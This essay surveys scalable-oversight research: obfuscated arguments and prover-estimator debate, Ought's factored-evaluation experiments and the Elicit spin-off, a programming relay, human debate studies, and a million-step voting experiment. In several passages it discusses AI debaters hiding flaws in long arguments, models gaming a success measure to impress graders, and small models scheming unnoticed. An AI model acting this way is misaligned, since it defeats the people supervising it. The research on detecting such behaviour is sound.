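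Ought had every step of its small trees judged, so someone saw the flawed one. But debate and amplification were meant to handle enormous arguments, and people can check only a small part of those. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like that. They wrote that experts are often right to be 90% confident even when they can't write down an argument that a layperson could check, because their confidence rests partly on experience. The paragraph about Ruth is a small example of this problem.

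### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the main reply. They designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator* gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim where the estimate is supposedly wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
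4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and it earns more when the errors are larger. The estimator also has to be consistent, since the prover can earn a reward when the estimates for the subclaims don't fit the earlier estimate for the claim above them.

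Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover has to pick one, most likely a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level down, the error shrinks to about one point. A prover who can't find the flaw therefore gains very little from hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do this, on average, with not much more effort than the prover, provided that each claim has only a few subclaims.

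The estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover by doubting every step of a long argument a little. To win, an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion is unlikely to change because of such small doubts, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer has probability at most ε of being wrong. (The definition in their 2025 version made the main theorem wrong, and they corrected it in July 2026.) A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, so the stability assumption affects how many true claims the method can establish but does not cause it to reward lying.

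Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Under a rule like Ought's weakest-link rule, one error is enough, so ρ equals the number of subclaims and the rule is as unstable as any rule can be.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) calculated how many debates this requires. In their simpler version of the protocol, the second debater either objects that an argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a random subclaim to examine. The number of debates needed to catch a false claim grows as ρ^d, where d is the depth of the tree. A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim needs on the order of 64 debates with two-thirds majorities. With a weakest-link rule it needs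 on the order of 970,000, which is no better than checking the whole tree. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask human judges questions.

The method's usefulness therefore depends largely on how many questions have stable arguments. In their informal summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote that such arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but that they hadn't settled whether most questions have them in practice. Barnes replied that the method doesn't solve her original examples, since it excludes any argument in which errors can add up. A majority rule might work better for some of Ought's claims, such as those about whether a reviewer liked a film, because they depend on many weak signs, none of them essential.

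The method also assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims correctly when it is honest, and that the two players have similar abilities. Irving acknowledged that a much stronger prover might use arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The proofs also treat the human's final judgment as the truth. When a commenter asked what happens if people are systematically biased, Irving agreed that this was "a big issue". Ought's judges had a bias of this kind, because they leaned towards "true".

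In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover and the estimator on reading comprehension questions, with larger models standing in for the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way such models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. That is hard to establish with models of one to eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and they list model size as a limitation. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the models failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide a flaw.

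## Ought's move to Elicit and later tests of factored cognition

In November 2020, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, a software tool for forecasters. So when Ought published its list of remedies in January 2020, it had already ended the experiments that could have tested them.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, later commented on the post in which Evans had announced the results. He asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought had talked about, and what that implied for alignment schemes built on factored cognition. As of September 2025, nobody had replied.

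The closest thing to an answer came in August 2022, when Ought took questions on an online forum and someone asked why it was building a product instead of working on alignment directly. Stuhlmüller replied that in the early experiments, choosing the right task felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or the task needed to be simpler. He said the findings "seemed brittle" and thought they were unlikely to hold up in real use. A product, by contrast, gave Ought definite tasks to study. This could also be why Ought ended the experiments, but Stuhlmüller was answering a different question and didn't say so.

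Ought still saw a role for the idea when it introduced Elicit, writing that AI systems would probably need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate" to outperform people at this kind of reasoning.

In the first version of Elicit, a forecaster entered a few probabilities, and Elicit drew the full distribution and showed what else they implied. Ought planned for language models to gradually take over more of the reasoning, until Elicit could suggest a complete breakdown of a question. The forecaster would then check individual parts, even if the whole breakdown was too much to evaluate. This resembles factored evaluation, except that one person can look at every part.

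In 2021, Ought turned Elicit into an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Stuhlmüller later explained that the bottleneck for many forecasting questions was the research and reasoning behind the forecast, not the forecasting software.

### "Supervise process, not outcomes"

By 2022, Ought was describing its goal in a new way, by distinguishing between two kinds of machine learning systems. Developers train an *outcome-based* system as a whole, according to how good its final results are. They build a *process-based* system out of steps that people can understand, and they supervise each step directly.

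Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) uses the James Webb Space Telescope to illustrate trust in a process. Engineers had not seen earlier copies succeed, but they expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought thought of literature reviews in the same way. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for studies, check whether each one covers similar people, discard those that aren't randomized trials or have a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. They can trust the answer if each step was sound.

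In its 2022 question session, Ought showed how Elicit might split up the question "Was this a double-blind study?" into smaller ones, roughly as follows:

- Was the treatment hidden from the participants?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs discuss placebos?
      - Does a given paragraph report that the study used one?
  - Could participants tell whether they were getting the placebo?
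- Was the treatment hidden from the researchers?

At the lowest level, a language model reads one paragraph and returns a confidence level and the most relevant phrases. This looks a lot like a claim tree, but the steps are easier to judge because a paragraph usually either mentions a placebo or doesn't, and the scientists who wrote it weren't trying to fool the model.

The answers also combine differently, because one paragraph that mentions a placebo is enough for a "yes". A single false "yes" can therefore make the final answer wrong. If the model gives a false "yes" for 1% of paragraphs, about 45% of 60-paragraph papers without a placebo will get at least one. Picking out the relevant paragraphs first reduces that risk, but this step can miss the right paragraph.

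Ought preferred process-based systems for two reasons. These systems can work on tasks where results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts for the next 30 years. They also give an AI less chance to game a measure of success, for instance by making results look good to the people who grade them. But Ought conceded that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve its score on any one metric, and that this approach already dominated computer vision and language processing.

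One questioner worried that the AI models handling the individual steps might have bad aims. Stuhlmüller answered that small models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that developers can test narrow tasks more thoroughly. This is a reasonable case for supervising small steps, but it assumes that good steps add up to a good answer, which Ought had been trying to test in its experiments with people.

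Interest in the approach continued after Ought stopped working on it. According to a January 2025 note in the essay *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, the approach is now also called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

### Elicit becomes a company

In September 2023, Ought spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. A board of Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the decision, with an independent valuation of the property. Ought kept a stake in Elicit and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors.

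Elicit grew quickly, from about 1,500 monthly users in April 2022 to about 10,000 that August. When it announced the spin-off and $9 million in funding, Elicit reported that more than 200,000 researchers used it each month. By February 2025, when it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, it reported more than 400,000 a month. In December 2025, Elicit (2025) announced that users could screen the full texts of papers for systematic reviews and extract data from figures. The job site Simplify reports that Elicit now claims five million users, but it doesn't give a period, so the number may not be comparable with the monthly ones.

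Commercial success is only weak evidence for factored cognition. Researchers may like Elicit because it finds papers quickly, whether or not splitting up the reasoning makes the answers more accurate. In 2022, Ought checked Elicit's answers using user feedback and contractor evaluations, and said it would probably run a formal trial at some point.

### The programming relay

Ought's older experiments continued to influence the debate about factored cognition. In one, a relay in late 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns working on a puzzle. Ben Goldhaber, who led the relay, and Owain Evans published a full account in 2020.

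The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each new player received the code written so far and a shared document of notes. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone.

The 103 volunteers solved only four of the 40 problems, but they spent just 48 hours on them in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so each of these got at most 50 minutes of work. A single programmer might not have finished many of the problems in the time their chains had.

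The longest chain had 41 players and failed partly because of an error in one line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. One participant later recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his entire turn reading it. He made the most progress when earlier players had left him a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the problem.

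Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these puzzles than one person working alone, and noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously. The relay tested factored generation, since the players had to produce a solution. It split the work by time, and each player could read everything the previous players had left, so it doesn't replicate the claim-tree experiment, in which judges evaluated finished arguments and each saw only one step.

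### Are people bad at splitting up problems?

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the relay had failed just as one should expect. He called his post a one-sided rant, harsher than his considered opinion. He drew his main evidence from ordinary working life.

Wentworth's example was a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected an owner who is also an expert in contract law to get a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. Companies have had strong incentives to solve this kind of problem for centuries and still haven't found a good general solution.

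Another commenter gave an example from his engineering projects, where the best fix for a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. Only someone who understood both would notice that. If this is typical, dividing the work among more people with less time each makes things worse.

Wentworth had also heard from a relay participant that the notes were mostly useless, and that the relay solved problems when one person ignored the notes and did all the work in a single turn. The published account is more mixed. In three attempts at one puzzle, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer.

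Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that companies and relays are poor models for a system made of AI workers. He had predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be far too short for one of the harder puzzles. He thought AI workers would have some advantages:

- They could all be copies of one model, so developers would need to work out an elaborate protocol only once. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee.
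- They might simply try to do the task, without the personal aims that cause office politics.
- There could be vastly more of them. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if so much depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He was unimpressed by the numbers because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that shared aims would help enough, because at startups where he had worked, about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

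Ought's claim trees came with a protocol in which staff laid out each argument in a standard format, so judges didn't have to coordinate with anyone. The judges still disagreed widely about single steps. With a good protocol, workers may not have to read ten pages of someone else's notes, but they still have to judge whether a quote supports a claim.

Using identical workers could make that problem worse. In Ought's data, the best sign of a bad step was one judge who strongly doubted it while others accepted it. Copies of a single model would tend to make the same mistakes, so there might be no such doubter.

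### Judges who hear both sides

Some experiments with one- and two-turn debates gave negative results. Stuhlmüller asked whether these results reflected a basic limit on supervisors who see little of the material, or depended on how the researchers had let people interact with the models. A larger study with human debaters supports the second explanation.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters. Two debaters with access to the story defended different answers, one right and one wrong, before a judge who hadn't read it. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with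 a small penalty for every extra round.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant got twice as much space per round, so judges in both settings could receive the same amount of text.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In debates, they saw 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

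The result is encouraging, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also introduced the consultancies four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed during the study. Their additional checks only partly controlled for these changes.

A wrong verdict could have more than one cause. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Better debaters and more patient judges might prevent some of these errors. But even when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time, which is a problem for any method that relies on confident verdicts.

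The 84% isn't comparable to the 69% accuracy of Ought's best depth-2 result because the tasks were too different. The debate judges chose between two answers, one of which was always right, while Ought's judges rated a single argument. More importantly, each debate judge followed the whole exchange and could ask about anything that seemed missing.

The debaters could also explain why a quote was misleading, which Ought's second experts couldn't do. The study therefore supports Ought's proposal to let rebuttals make claims, but it didn't test judging steps in isolation.

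In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael described follow-up work with language models as debaters. Two studies using similar stories found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried other tasks, including exam questions with no source text to quote, and used weaker language models as judges. Michael said debate didn't show a benefit there. Quotes that the judge can trust may be part of why debate works on stories.

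### A million steps without an error

The clearest success of extreme decomposition is with language models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

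They used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for each move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and both became input for the next call.

To catch errors, Meyerson and colleagues repeated each step until one answer had three more votes than any other. They also discarded overly long or badly formatted responses, since these were often signs of faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

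The mathematics explains why voting was so effective. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999, a single call per step has almost no chance of completing a million steps, but requiring a three-vote lead raises the chance to about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

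This seems to stop errors from adding up in large trees, but it works only if judges are more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Ought's judges often didn't meet that condition, because they leaned towards "true" even in arguments for false claims. If 60% of judges would accept a particular flawed step, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong verdict more likely. A three-vote lead gives the wrong verdict 77% of the time, and a ten-vote lead gives it 98% of the time.

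Errors also have to be fairly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. A deceptive expert tries to lead judges into the same errors, which would make their errors less independent.

The puzzle also splits unusually cleanly into steps. A worker needs only the position of the disks and the previous move to apply the strategy, whereas in a film review, a sentence elsewhere in the text can reverse the meaning of a quote. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and described their experiment as a test of execution, separate from the insight needed to devise a plan. They left open which important problems people or models can break into steps this small.
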